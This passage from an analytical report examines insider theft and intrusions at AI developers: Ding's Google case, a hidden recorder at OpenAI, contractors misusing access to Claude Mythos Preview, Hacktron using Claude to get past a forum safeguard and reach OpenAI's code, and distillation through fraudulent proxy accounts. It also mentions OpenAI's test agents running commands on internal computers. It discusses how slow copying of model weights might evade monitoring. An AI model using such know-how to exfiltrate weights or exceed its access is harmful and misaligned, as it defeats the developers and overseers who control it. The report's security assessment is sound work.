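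Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September 2026. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports a sentence of one year in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a fine. Miller puts the fine at $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000. Both sides have appealed. The Justice Department wants the espionage counts reinstated, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

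As the judgment stands after the reversal, the case should be recorded as an employee stealing for his own company, a type of threat that RAND's third security level covers. It therefore offers little evidence on whether Google could withstand a state attacker, even if the appeal changes how the case is classified. An outsider who read only the January announcement, in which an FBI official described theft "on behalf of China's government", would classify it as state espionage.

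Whether anyone in China gained from the documents is also in dispute. Ding's lawyer told the jury that his client had never used, transferred or tried to sell them. In October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, three related entities and the start-up programme that had invested in Zhisuan. It said Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft of trade secrets. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation.

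### What 19 months show about Google's controls

The case is embarrassing for Google, which has large security resources and kept records of what Ding was doing, but still missed him for a year and a half. He was not a sophisticated thief either. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* summarises the judge as finding that the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft.

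He also exposed himself through actions unrelated to the copying, such as pitching a company under his own name at a public event in Beijing while still employed by Google. An insider passing files to an intelligence service would not need to meet investors or resign. Without that presentation, Google might have accepted his signed statement and let him leave, so catching him after 19 months looks more like luck than a typical result.

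The case can also be read more favourably to Google. Its logs went back to the first upload, so investigators could work out what he had taken and when. This gave prosecutors a case that a jury accepted in three hours. A company that cannot reconstruct a theft does not know what it has lost and cannot easily deter the next person. Google also noticed the December 2023 upload in less than a week. If that was because it had improved its monitoring since 2022, the 19-month delay was due to a system it had already replaced by the end of that period. But the indictment does not describe how he made that upload, so he may simply have used a clumsier method the second time.

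Some invented numbers help weigh the two readings. Suppose an outsider starts with a 30 per cent probability that Google had strong controls on insiders. Suppose also that a company with strong controls would take this long to notice such copying 10 per cent of the time, and an ordinary company 50 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.2, so the long delay lowers the estimate to 8 per cent. If 95 per cent of companies with strong controls could reconstruct the theft afterwards from their logs, and 60 per cent of ordinary ones could, Google's logs raise the estimate only to 12 per cent. The increase is small because many ordinary companies keep good logs too.

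Those figures depend on how one describes Google's controls, and both available descriptions come from parties with a stake in the case. Information counts as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to protect it, so prosecutors had reason to present Google's security as strong and the defence had reason to dispute that. Prosecutors wrote in the indictment that only employees whose work required it could open the secrets. Ding's lawyers argued that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied. Both statements could be true, since he copied 1,255 documents and prosecutors alleged that only 105 were trade secrets. The jury's verdict means that Google's measures were reasonable in the legal sense, a much lower standard than being able to stop a determined insider.

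### From documents to weights

Google's failure to protect design documents is some evidence of how well it protects weights, but weaker evidence than it might seem. The main difference is that many engineers need to read chip design documents to do their jobs, while almost nobody needs to read a weights file. A developer can let thousands of employees use a model while allowing a much smaller group to copy its weights. Developers do not publish the size of that group, so outsiders have to assume it is small.

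Weights are also harder to steal because of their size. At a generous half a megabyte per page, Ding's 14,000 pages come to about 7 gigabytes, or about 20 megabytes a day over the 346 days he was uploading to the first account. One terabyte of weights is more than 140 times as large, and he could not have moved it by copying text into a note-taking program.

However, size is weaker protection against a patient thief. One terabyte spread over the same 346 days is about 3 gigabytes a day, roughly an hour of high-definition video. Adding up everything one person has sent out over a year would reveal the theft, even though checking each transfer separately might not. But Google's investigators apparently did that kind of search for Ding only after they had another reason to suspect him.

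Someone who stole model weights slowly would face another difficulty that Ding did not. A competitor can use a tenth of a set of design documents but can't run a model with a tenth of its weights. The thief would have to go undetected until nearly all the weights were copied, and by then the model would be almost a year old.

A closer comparison for weights is the theft of something valuable, digital and available to few people. The State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) describes such a case, in which an employee of an American defence contractor stole eight zero-day exploits between 2022 and 2025. Such tools are presumably among a contractor's most closely guarded assets, yet he kept taking them for about three years. Limiting access to a few people therefore does not prevent theft by one of them. But exploits are probably far smaller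 than weights, so the contractor had less chance of noticing them being copied out.

The Ding case should therefore lower an outsider's confidence in Google's protection of model weights much less than their confidence in its protection of documents. Suppose the outsider thinks a company with strong controls on documents has a 50 per cent chance of strong controls on weights, and any other company has a 25 per cent chance. If the case lowers their estimate that Google has strong controls on documents from 30 per cent to 8, their estimate for weights falls only from about 33 per cent to 27. The fall would be steeper if the same team and software protected both, but Google has not published enough for outsiders to know whether they do.

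### Other accused insiders

Two other cases involve similar but unproven accusations. In February 2026 federal prosecutors in California charged three engineers with conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other technology companies, and with moving confidential files to unauthorised places, including Iran. The files allegedly concerned processor security, so this case is about chips and not AI models. Prosecutors allege that one of the engineers, who worked at Google, sent hundreds of files to an outside messaging platform. Google's security systems allegedly detected her in August 2023, and the company revoked her access. She then signed a statement denying that she had shared anything outside Google.

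If the allegations are true, Google caught one insider with its own monitoring while it was still missing another, and it accepted a written denial from each of them within a few months. Prosecutors also allege that the engineers later photographed computer screens. Photographs leave no trace in a company's network logs, so the kind of records used to convict Ding would not have helped. This method would not work for stealing model weights, however, because a terabyte of numbers is too much to photograph.

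In the other case, a civil suit filed in August 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI accused a former engineer of copying confidential material to a personal device shortly before he left for a job at OpenAI. This case bears more directly on how AI developers guard their models, since xAI is itself a frontier developer. xAI alleged that it discovered the copying within weeks, from the logs of software meant to stop data from leaving the company.

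A few weeks is much better than 19 months, but it doesn't show that xAI had better controls than Google. Companies often check the recent activity of people who resign, and the xAI engineer allegedly did his copying just before he left. Ding finished most of his copying seven months before he resigned, so a check of his last few weeks would have missed nearly all of it. A civil suit is also weaker evidence than a criminal conviction, because the company chooses what to allege, and xAI had a commercial reason to accuse someone leaving for a rival.

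Court records include only known or suspected insiders, so the delays in those records are biased towards short ones. Suppose ten people began copying files from AI developers in 2022, and each had a 30 per cent chance each year of being exposed. After four years, the companies would have exposed seven or eight of them, on average in their second year. The true average would be more than three years, because the people who take longest to catch would not yet be in the record.

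Prosecution filters the cases further. A company with poor logs could not give prosecutors enough evidence, so the companies in these cases tend to have good logs. Google's logs are evidence about Google, but an outsider should not assume that other developers could reconstruct a theft as well. Some companies will also prefer to dismiss an employee quietly, especially if a trial would let defence lawyers question their security in public, as Ding's did.

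Ding had a seat on a flight to Beijing for the day after the FBI searched his home. If Google had heard about the investor conference two weeks later than it did, he would probably have been in China, and there might have been an indictment but no trial. Most of what outsiders know about the 160,000 people with access, the disputed labels and the total of 14,000 pages comes from the trial and the hearings that followed it.

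## The recording device in OpenAI's meeting room

OpenAI found a hidden recorder in one of its meeting rooms about two days after someone put it there, whereas Google took 19 months to find the files that Linwei Ding had copied. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, over the recorder. He denies the charge and is presumed innocent.

### The recorder and the charge

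Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, joined OpenAI in July 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found the recorder around 30 September 2026, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Meetings there often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. The device was about the size of a thumb, had a microphone and was hidden in toilet paper, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested after hiding recording device in conference room*.

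OpenAI concluded that someone had installed the device around 28 September. *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the company asked its own AI models to identify the device. The contents were encrypted, so OpenAI could not tell from the device what it had lost. Al-Monitor's *Saudi employee arrested for allegedly bugging OpenAI office* (2026) noted that it was unclear what, if anything, the device had collected.

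OpenAI's cameras and an unattended bag pointed to Alfozan. Footage from before the discovery showed him near the room on several dates, although he had no permission to enter it or attend meetings there. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarises a second Justice Department release, reports that prosecutors allege he entered the room on 5 October and appeared to look behind the television. They also allege that he left a bag in another room that day, and that OpenAI's security staff opened it and found his wallet, his ID and a second, similar recorder. The footage of him near the room is fairly weak evidence because he worked for the company, but the second recorder is much stronger evidence.

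Prosecutors also say that before 28 September he used a productivity tool to ask about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms, room capacities and calendars. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*, they say he also used his wife's chatbot account to research how to build a recorder that runs continuously, allows live listening and encrypts its memory card.

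The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and a court unsealed the complaint four days later. OpenAI fired him, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026). The complaint charges him only with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and the arrest a surprise, according to Forlini's *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'* (2026). He pleaded not guilty in early November, according to a CNBC report relayed by RIA Novosti's *Подозреваемый в прослушке офиса OpenAI в США не признает себя виновным* (2026).

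### What prosecutors say about Saudi Arabia

Most of what prosecutors have said about Saudi Arabia comes from the bail argument over whether Alfozan would flee. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article, prosecutors say he exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, who was allegedly recruiting him for a job on a planned Saudi AI project. In May 2026 the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the US did, and he allegedly answered "100", which prosecutors read as agreement.

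The FBI said the family had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia via Istanbul (Gioino, 2026, *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*). The flight was due on 12 October, three days after the arrest. The engineer's lawyer said the ticket was "prepaid", and the defence disputes that he was likely to flee. His wife and infant son left without him. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports the allegation that a Saudi military official bought their business-class tickets. Other accounts differ on which of the family's several bookings the Saudi government paid for.

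On 19 October the magistrate judge, Alex Tse, ordered Alfozan held without bail. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to cover his whole bond. Tse asked whether the offer would still apply if he set the bond at $10 million, and said it looked like "a blank check". On 24 November Tse changed his mind and granted release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said. Free Malaysia Today's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that Alfozan must pay half the bond and that three long-term friends guarantee the rest. Alfozan must also wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California.

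Tse was ruling on whether the existing charge justified jail, so his remark does not rule out that Alfozan was spying. It accurately describes the case at the end of November, when interception was still the only charge. No one has alleged in court that Saudi Arabia ordered the recording, paid for it or received anything from it. Prosecutors have come closest in a filing quoted in Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). They wrote that his conduct was criminal whether he wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. They also said more serious charges might follow.

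Officials spoke more freely outside court. In the Justice Department's release, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the arrest to protecting American technology from "foreign threats". The Ding case showed that such statements can go far beyond what prosecutors prove.

The Saudi contacts are weaker evidence of state direction than they seem. A government building an AI industry would court an OpenAI engineer whether or not he was stealing from his employer, and a consulate may help a jailed citizen for reasons unrelated to espionage. The flights are harder to explain as routine, since governments do not usually buy business-class seats for an engineer's family, but a government that was recruiting him might do so. Until prosecutors allege more, the case belongs with those of employees suspected of acting for themselves, though state involvement remains possible.

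### What a two-day discovery shows

If the recorder was installed on 28 September, OpenAI found it two days later and took another five days to connect it with Alfozan. Two days is much shorter than Ding's 19 months, but it could reflect either good security, such as weekly sweeps of executive rooms for hidden devices, or chance. The Justice Department credits the discovery to "OpenAI personnel", which could mean security staff on a routine sweep, a technician fixing the television or someone who happened to look behind it.

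The short delay is only weak evidence of which it was. Suppose the recordings are on a memory card, so the person who plants the recorder comes back for it after a week. The table compares three invented companies. In the third, nobody searches for devices, but each day there is a 5 per cent chance that someone finds the recorder by accident.

| How the company finds devices | Found within a week | Found within two days | Share of finds that take two days or less |
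|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeps every week | 100% | 29% | 29% |
| Sweeps every four weeks | 25% | 7% | 29% |
| By chance only | 30% | 10% | 32% |

The last column is nearly the same for all three. If a device's owner collects it after a week, any discovery must happen within that week, even at a company that never searches. If the recorder could transmit, as the alleged questions about live listening might suggest, its owner could have left it in place for months. Finding it after two days would then favour weekly sweeps over chance discovery by about three to one.

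Finding the device at all is better evidence, but only if it was the only one. If people had planted three recorders in OpenAI's rooms over the years, a company that relied on chance would have found at least one 66 per cent of the time, and outsiders would have heard about that one. There is no public evidence of earlier devices, but an undiscovered device would leave none.

The two-day delay in detection also applies only to the recorder. *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reports that prosecutors also accuse Alfozan of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential files. If that is true, and if OpenAI learned of it only after the recorder had drawn attention to him, its file monitoring missed him much as Google's missed Ding. He had worked there for more than 14 months when the recorder was discovered,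 so this activity could have gone undetected for much longer than two days.

The evidence about OpenAI's insider controls is mixed. Someone got a recorder into an executive room and, if the later allegations are right, an employee also took files. But OpenAI found the device, had usable camera footage and identified a suspect before he left the country. A likelihood ratio near 1 seems fair until a trial shows how OpenAI found the device.

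We can infer even less from this case about the security of model weights, because a microphone can't capture them. But a recorder in an executive meeting room can pick up people explaining how they trained a model or discussing how they protect it.

### Why hiring checks and access rules did not prevent it

Hiring checks look at an applicant's past, and the alleged recording took place more than a year after Alfozan joined. He worked under his own name and had a conventional career. His LinkedIn profile listed an earlier job at Meta, according to *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026). Some of the alleged messages with the Saudi royal may date from before he was hired, but an ordinary employer cannot read an applicant's private messages. It could ask about foreign contacts but would have to rely on an honest answer.

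Stricter checks would also flag many innocent people. Suppose ten in 10,000 applicants would steal from the company, and a check flags half of them but also 5 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 505 people, of whom five would be thieves. Rejecting all of them would turn away about 100 honest applicants for every thief, and the other five thieves would still get in. Nationality would be an especially poor test, because many of the industry's engineers come from abroad and few of them have been accused of anything.

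Access rules failed in a more basic way. Prosecutors say Alfozan entered the conference room on 5 October without authority to do so. Perhaps the door was unlocked, his badge worked or someone let him in. OpenAI had known about the recorder for five days by then, so it may have left the room open on purpose to see who came back, but that would not explain how the recorder got there.

An employee can already get past the reception desk and outer doors, and attracts less suspicion than an outsider. Walking past a meeting room or looking up its calendar is ordinary at work. If the allegations are true, OpenAI could have spotted the preparations only by noticing that one engineer was unusually interested in rooms he had no reason to use. Checking one suspect's records afterwards is much easier than picking him out in advance from thousands of colleagues.

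### Guarding staff and offices

Developers appear to have spent heavily on this problem. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a November 2026 Financial Times article on their defences. OpenAI has hired from the CIA. It closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Its head of corporate security since August 2025, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Its board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency.

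Anthropic has recruited people from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, in which they watch its own staff. In 2025 it also set up a national security advisory council, whose members include David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA. The company told the Financial Times that it uses strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

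Anthropic described the threat more specifically in the filing for its share sale in November 2026. It told investors that it had been, and expected to remain, "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees after they join.

Companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning that something could happen is weak evidence. The statement about false identities is stronger evidence because it concerns something that has already happened, and a company can get into legal trouble for making false statements to investors. But an applicant with a false name may be a spy, a fraudster who wants the salary or someone hiding a criminal record. Anthropic says these people sought jobs, which doesn't rule out that some were hired. The company can also report only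 the false identities it noticed.

Identity checks also address a different problem from the one OpenAI faced. Alfozan and Ding both worked under their real names. Separate meeting areas and internal monitoring are more relevant, since they might have stopped a recorder. If OpenAI had already separated its meeting areas by September 2026, someone got past that separation. If it did so afterwards, the change is a sensible reaction, but nobody outside the company has yet seen it tested.

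These measures are better evidence of how threatened the companies feel than of how well protected they are. Suppose a developer has a 90 per cent chance of hiring intelligence veterans and closing off parts of its offices if it believes spies are targeting it, and a 30 per cent chance if it does not. The likelihood ratio is 3, so seeing these measures should raise an outsider's estimate that the developer feels threatened from 50 per cent to 75 per cent. But a badly protected company that has recently been alarmed will take much the same steps as a well-protected one. If 95 per cent of developers with strong defences take these steps and 80 per cent of ordinary ones do, the ratio is only about 1.2, and an outsider's estimate that the defences are strong rises from 30 per cent to 34 per cent.

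Hiring security staff also doesn't guarantee results. OpenAI had employed an FBI veteran as head of security for more than a year when the recorder appeared in its conference room. His team's work may have led to its discovery, or a technician may have found it by luck. The Financial Times relied partly on people familiar with the companies' plans, some of which may not yet be in place.

A company could pay people to hide dummy recorders in its meeting rooms and apply for jobs with forged papers, then publish how many of each it caught and how quickly. If it caught 18 of 20 false applicants, outsiders would learn more about its security than they do from a list of former CIA officers on its staff. Publishing a poor result would invite more attempts, which may be why companies prefer to announce the hires.

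## Three cases of unauthorised access at AI developers, 2023 to 2026

In July 2026 researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm, tested how far they could get into OpenAI and reached its private code in under three days. The firm later published the result. Earlier, a hacker had got past OpenAI's defences in 2023 and copied internal discussions, and contractors had got past Anthropic's in the spring of 2026 and used restricted models. Outsiders can learn more from these cases than from a blocked email, because somebody got in. But none is known to have been a state operation or to have reached model weights.

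### The OpenAI discussion forum

Early in 2023, a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its AI from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The New York Times reported the intrusion on 4 July 2024, citing two people familiar with it. The article, which The Star also ran as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), said the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI.

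That is good evidence about those systems' security only if the hacker tried to enter them, and he or she may have been content with the forum. OpenAI may also have looked for signs of a deeper intrusion and found none, but that would be reassuring only if its logs could have shown one.

The forum itself was valuable because it held employees' written conversations about the latest technology. Nobody has published the copied details, so outsiders cannot tell how useful they were.

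*OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that OpenAI's executives told employees about the hack at a company-wide meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government (Verdict, 2024). The company did not alert the FBI or any other law enforcement agency (Fortune, 2024).

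The first reason is common, since companies usually have a duty to tell people whose data they have lost. But copying a model's weights would not involve taking customer data either. OpenAI might well treat stolen weights as far more serious than forum posts, but by the reasoning it gave in 2023, it could also have chosen not to disclose that theft if it thought the thief was a private person.

That proviso depends on a judgement that victims often get wrong. Proofpoint had the malware from the 2024 phishing emails and still would not firmly attribute the emails to a state. Suppose one in five intruders of this kind works for a government, and the victim would judge 90 per cent of the private hackers and half of the government ones to be private individuals. About 12 per cent of the intruders judged to be private would then work for a government. The FBI might have recognised the OpenAI intruder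 from other cases, but OpenAI did not ask it.

Some employees thought OpenAI was too relaxed about security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us* reports that staff worried that if a private individual could break in, foreign governments could too.

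### The contractors with access to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic described the second case in a risk report published on 14 August 2026. AI developers pay outside vendors for data labelling, in which workers write and rate training examples. A few workers at such vendors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key. They then used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). One of the models was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking.

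Anthropic learned of the unauthorised access from an outside tip in April 2026. By then the path had been open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview had been available through it for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the path the same day. It stated that nobody took model weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the access ran through the vendor's environment, not the service that paying customers use.

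Bloomberg had probably already reported this incident on 21 April. In *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), an unnamed person said that a handful of users in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced it, which Tech Brew (2026) gives as 7 April. According to Fortune (2026), one member of the group worked for a contractor, and Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating possible access through a vendor. The Next Web reported in April that the group had apparently guessed the model's web address from the pattern of earlier ones, while the risk report describes a stolen key. An intruder might have needed both, so these could still be the same event.

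If they are, Bloomberg may have been the source of the tip, since reporters normally ask a company for comment before they publish. This is a guess, but it is consistent with the dates.

The group used Mythos regularly but not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Its members collected information about unreleased models and seem to have been enthusiasts. An intelligence service with the same key could have put the model to a more serious use, since it excels at finding ways into computers. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worried most that someone could have used the access for distillation.

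A spy might not have needed to find a flaw in the platform. About 50,000 people worked on Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, and vendors, not Anthropic, vetted them. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that a hostile person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. It also admitted that its previous risk report, from February, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", so it was probably not watching this route closely.

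### The Hacktron test

Hacktron, a start-up that tests software for security flaws, began its work on OpenAI on 23 July 2026, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes the team as three researchers in India. They used Anthropic's Claude in this work.

The researchers started with OpenAI's user forum, which runs on another organisation's software. One component of that software had a flaw that its makers had fixed about a year earlier, but the forum still used the old version, according to Deutscher's *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (2026). A second weakness, in how OpenAI had set up its staff sign-in system, let the researchers take over an employee's account. That account gave them access to the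 company's private code on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code. Sources told the Wall Street Journal that the code contained "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets". Hacktron wrote that it reached the code less than 72 hours after its first discovery, according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026).

Hacktron contacted OpenAI about three hours after getting into the forum, and OpenAI released a fix within 14 hours. It also cancelled the affected sign-in sessions and paid the researchers a $6,500 reward for reporting the flaw.

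The researchers' first attempt, made with an older Claude model, failed against a safeguard on OpenAI's forum. The next day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, and the researchers used it to get past the safeguard. Bradbury (2026), in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*, concludes that AI is quickly making sophisticated hacking easier. If so, evidence about a developer's defences also goes out of date quickly, because a system that kept out a small team in 2024 may not keep out a similar team now.

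In the same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing ran commands on the company's internal computers, so an intruder can be an AI system that starts inside the company.

### Who noticed, and how soon

| | OpenAI forum | Anthropic contractors | Hacktron at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who got in | A hacker whom OpenAI took for a private individual | A few workers at data-labelling vendors | Three security researchers |
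| What they reached | Staff discussions of AI designs | Use of several models, including Mythos Preview | An employee's account and private code |
| Who noticed | Not reported | Someone outside Anthropic | The researchers told OpenAI |
| How long it lasted | Not reported | Several weeks, about two of them with Mythos Preview | Under three days from first discovery to private code |
| When and how the public learned | July 2024, from the New York Times | Probably April 2026, from Bloomberg; August 2026, from Anthropic | September 2026, from Hacktron |

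In both 2026 cases, the company learned of the intrusion from an outsider. OpenAI's account of the 2024 phishing emails also begins with an outside tip. This pattern may not reflect poor detection, because the public record would probably show it even if developers were good at noticing intruders. Companies can keep quiet about the intrusions they detect themselves, while outsiders can disclose the ones they find.

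Suppose a developer notices 15 intrusions itself and outsiders alert it to another five. If the developer publishes one of its 15, and three of the other five become public because somebody talks, people hear of four cases. Outsiders found three of those four, but only a quarter of all the intrusions. The cases therefore show that Anthropic's monitoring missed something for several weeks, but not how many intruders it caught.

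Both companies responded to unauthorised access much faster than they detected it. Anthropic's 90 minutes and OpenAI's 14 hours both start from when somebody told them about it. Anthropic's response time was less than half a per cent of the two weeks during which the contractors could use Mythos Preview. Fast containment limits the damage only if the intruder has not already finished.

A thief who could reach a terabyte of weights would need to copy about 70 gigabytes a day to take them all in two weeks. That is roughly the traffic of one high-definition video stream running day and night, so two weeks would be long enough unless the developer monitored or limited outgoing data. The contractors could not copy the weights because their key only let them send questions to the model.

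The Hacktron researchers spent only a few days on OpenAI, but the makers of the faulty component had published their fix about a year before, and anyone who read it could have worked out the flaw. OpenAI's forum may have been open to other intruders for much of that year. The three people who reported the flaw are unlikely to be the only ones who looked for it, but only OpenAI's logs could show whether anyone else exploited it.

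### How long the public waited

The public seems to have learned of all three cases first from someone other than the developer. The 2023 forum intrusion took the longest to become public, more than 14 months after OpenAI told its staff. Hundreds of people, the whole company, knew by April 2023, yet it took over a year for two of them to tell a reporter. An intrusion known only to a few security staff and executives could stay secret much longer. Bigger and older technology firms have also withheld news of intrusions, so the practice is not unique to AI developers.

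The delay before publication in the Hacktron case is easier to defend, because it probably made OpenAI's users safer. The researchers reported the flaws on 24 July and published their account on 13 September, about seven weeks later. Security researchers commonly wait so that a company can fix a flaw before others learn how to use it, and Hacktron had found related flaws at other companies that also needed time to fix them.

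Anthropic's full account came nearly four months after the tip. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) set the expectation of a new report every three to six months. An incident just after the August report might not be disclosed until the next one, due on that schedule between mid-November and mid-February. Anthropic can announce a serious incident sooner, but a lack of bad news between reports is only weak evidence to outsiders that no incident has occurred.

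The August report still deserves some credit. Bloomberg had already published the Mythos story, so confirming it did Anthropic little further harm. But Anthropic also disclosed a more embarrassing failure in the report: for eleven months its filters against biological weapons had not run on any of the vendors' traffic, about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters had also turned off the logging of suspicious requests. thezvi had a moderately favourable view, having expected mistakes at least as bad but not that Anthropic would publish them.

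If outsiders judge developers by counting known incidents, a developer that discloses its incidents will look worse than one that doesn't. For example, a ranking based on public records in early 2024 would have included no break-in at OpenAI, although its employees knew about the intrusion into its forum.

### From weak intruders to strong ones

Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026) suggested that if a group of AI enthusiasts could get access to Anthropic's Mythos, it was reasonable to assume that the intelligence agencies of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran had done so too. OpenAI's staff had drawn the same conclusion about their own company in 2023.

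The argument is sound when applied to the same system. An intelligence agency can do almost anything a group of hobbyists can, including placing someone at a vendor with thousands of workers, so it is reasonable to think that a state could have used Mythos Preview in April 2026 or read OpenAI's forum in 2023. This does not show that one did, since an agency would also have had to know about the opening and want to use it. The path to Mythos Preview was open for only about two weeks.

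The argument is much weaker when it moves from these systems to the weights, and the three cases differ in how far from the weights they ended. The forum held text about models and was separate from the systems that store them. The contractors' questions went to computers that held the weights of Mythos Preview, but those computers sent back only answers. Anthropic lists separate controls on the weights themselves, such as approval by two people and limits on outgoing data, according to ai.rud.is, and an API key gets round neither. (Anthropic does not claim that the controls would stop a state.)

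Hacktron probably came closest. An intruder can learn from private code how a company trains its models, where it keeps things and which accounts have access to them. The researchers were testers who reported what they found, whereas a spy would have kept going. Their result is therefore a minimum for what someone with that access could have reached, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much further that access extended.

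Whether a breach of an outer system should change an outsider's view of how secure the weights are depends on how closely the two are linked. Suppose a state attacker inside an outer system must still pass three barriers to reach the weights. At a careful developer, the attacker has a 30 per cent chance of passing each barrier and about a 3 per cent chance of passing all three. At a careless developer, the chances are 80 per cent and 51 per cent. An outsider who thinks the two kinds of developer equally likely would put the risk of the attacker reaching the weights at 27 per cent.

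Suppose a weak intruder gets into the outer system 10 per cent of the time at a careful developer and 50 per cent of the time at a careless one. If an intruder does get in, the probability that the developer is careless rises from 50 to 83 per cent, and the risk to the weights rises from 27 to 43 per cent. If a separate team guards the weights with its own systems, and does so equally well whatever happens elsewhere, the risk stays at 27 per cent.

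The Hacktron case provides some evidence that the barriers at OpenAI were linked. The same sign-in system handled employees' accounts on the user forum and their access to sensitive internal systems, so a flaw in the forum led to private code. Public reports do not establish whether access to weights also depended on that system. If it did, the researchers were closer to the weights than what they reached suggests, though OpenAI may also have required further checks that a stolen session would not pass.

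The attack took three people three days, or nine person-days, well within the several weeks that RAND allows its second class of attacker. OpenAI's private code was therefore not safe from an attack of that size, at least by a team with the latest Claude model. The later Financial Times estimate that put OpenAI at or just below SL3 is consistent with this, because the levels rate the protection of weights, and a company can protect its weights better than its code.

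Companies that pay for reports of flaws attract many testers, and the public hears mainly about those who succeed. If a hundred teams tried to reach OpenAI's code over a year and each had a 1 per cent chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 63 per cent. Hacktron's success would then be weak evidence about any one team's chances. But a state that prioritises OpenAI can also try a hundred times, and it does not have to report a success.

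## Extracting model capabilities through ordinary access

The contractors who reached Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 could send it questions but could not copy its weights. A rival company can gain a lot without breaking in or obtaining the weights, by collecting a model's answers and training its own model on them. This is called distillation, and in 2026 American developers and government agencies accused several Chinese companies of doing it on a very large scale. Distillation may reduce how often states try to steal weights, because a government has less reason to steal a model if its companies can copy the model's abilities cheaply.

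### How distillation works

A company that wants to distil a rival's model first needs access to it. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so Chinese companies generally go through proxy services known as transfer stations. Anthropic described in September 2026 how these services open thousands of accounts with false identities, stolen cards and stolen API keys, then pass their customers' requests through them. When a developer bans one account, the service switches to another. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, mentions one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

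The company's software then sends the model a huge number of prompts, chosen for the skills the company wants, and saves the answers. Next, the company adjusts the weights of its own model, which has already learned general language from a large body of text, until it gives similar answers to the same prompts. If the examples are varied enough, the company's model also gets better at problems that weren't among them.

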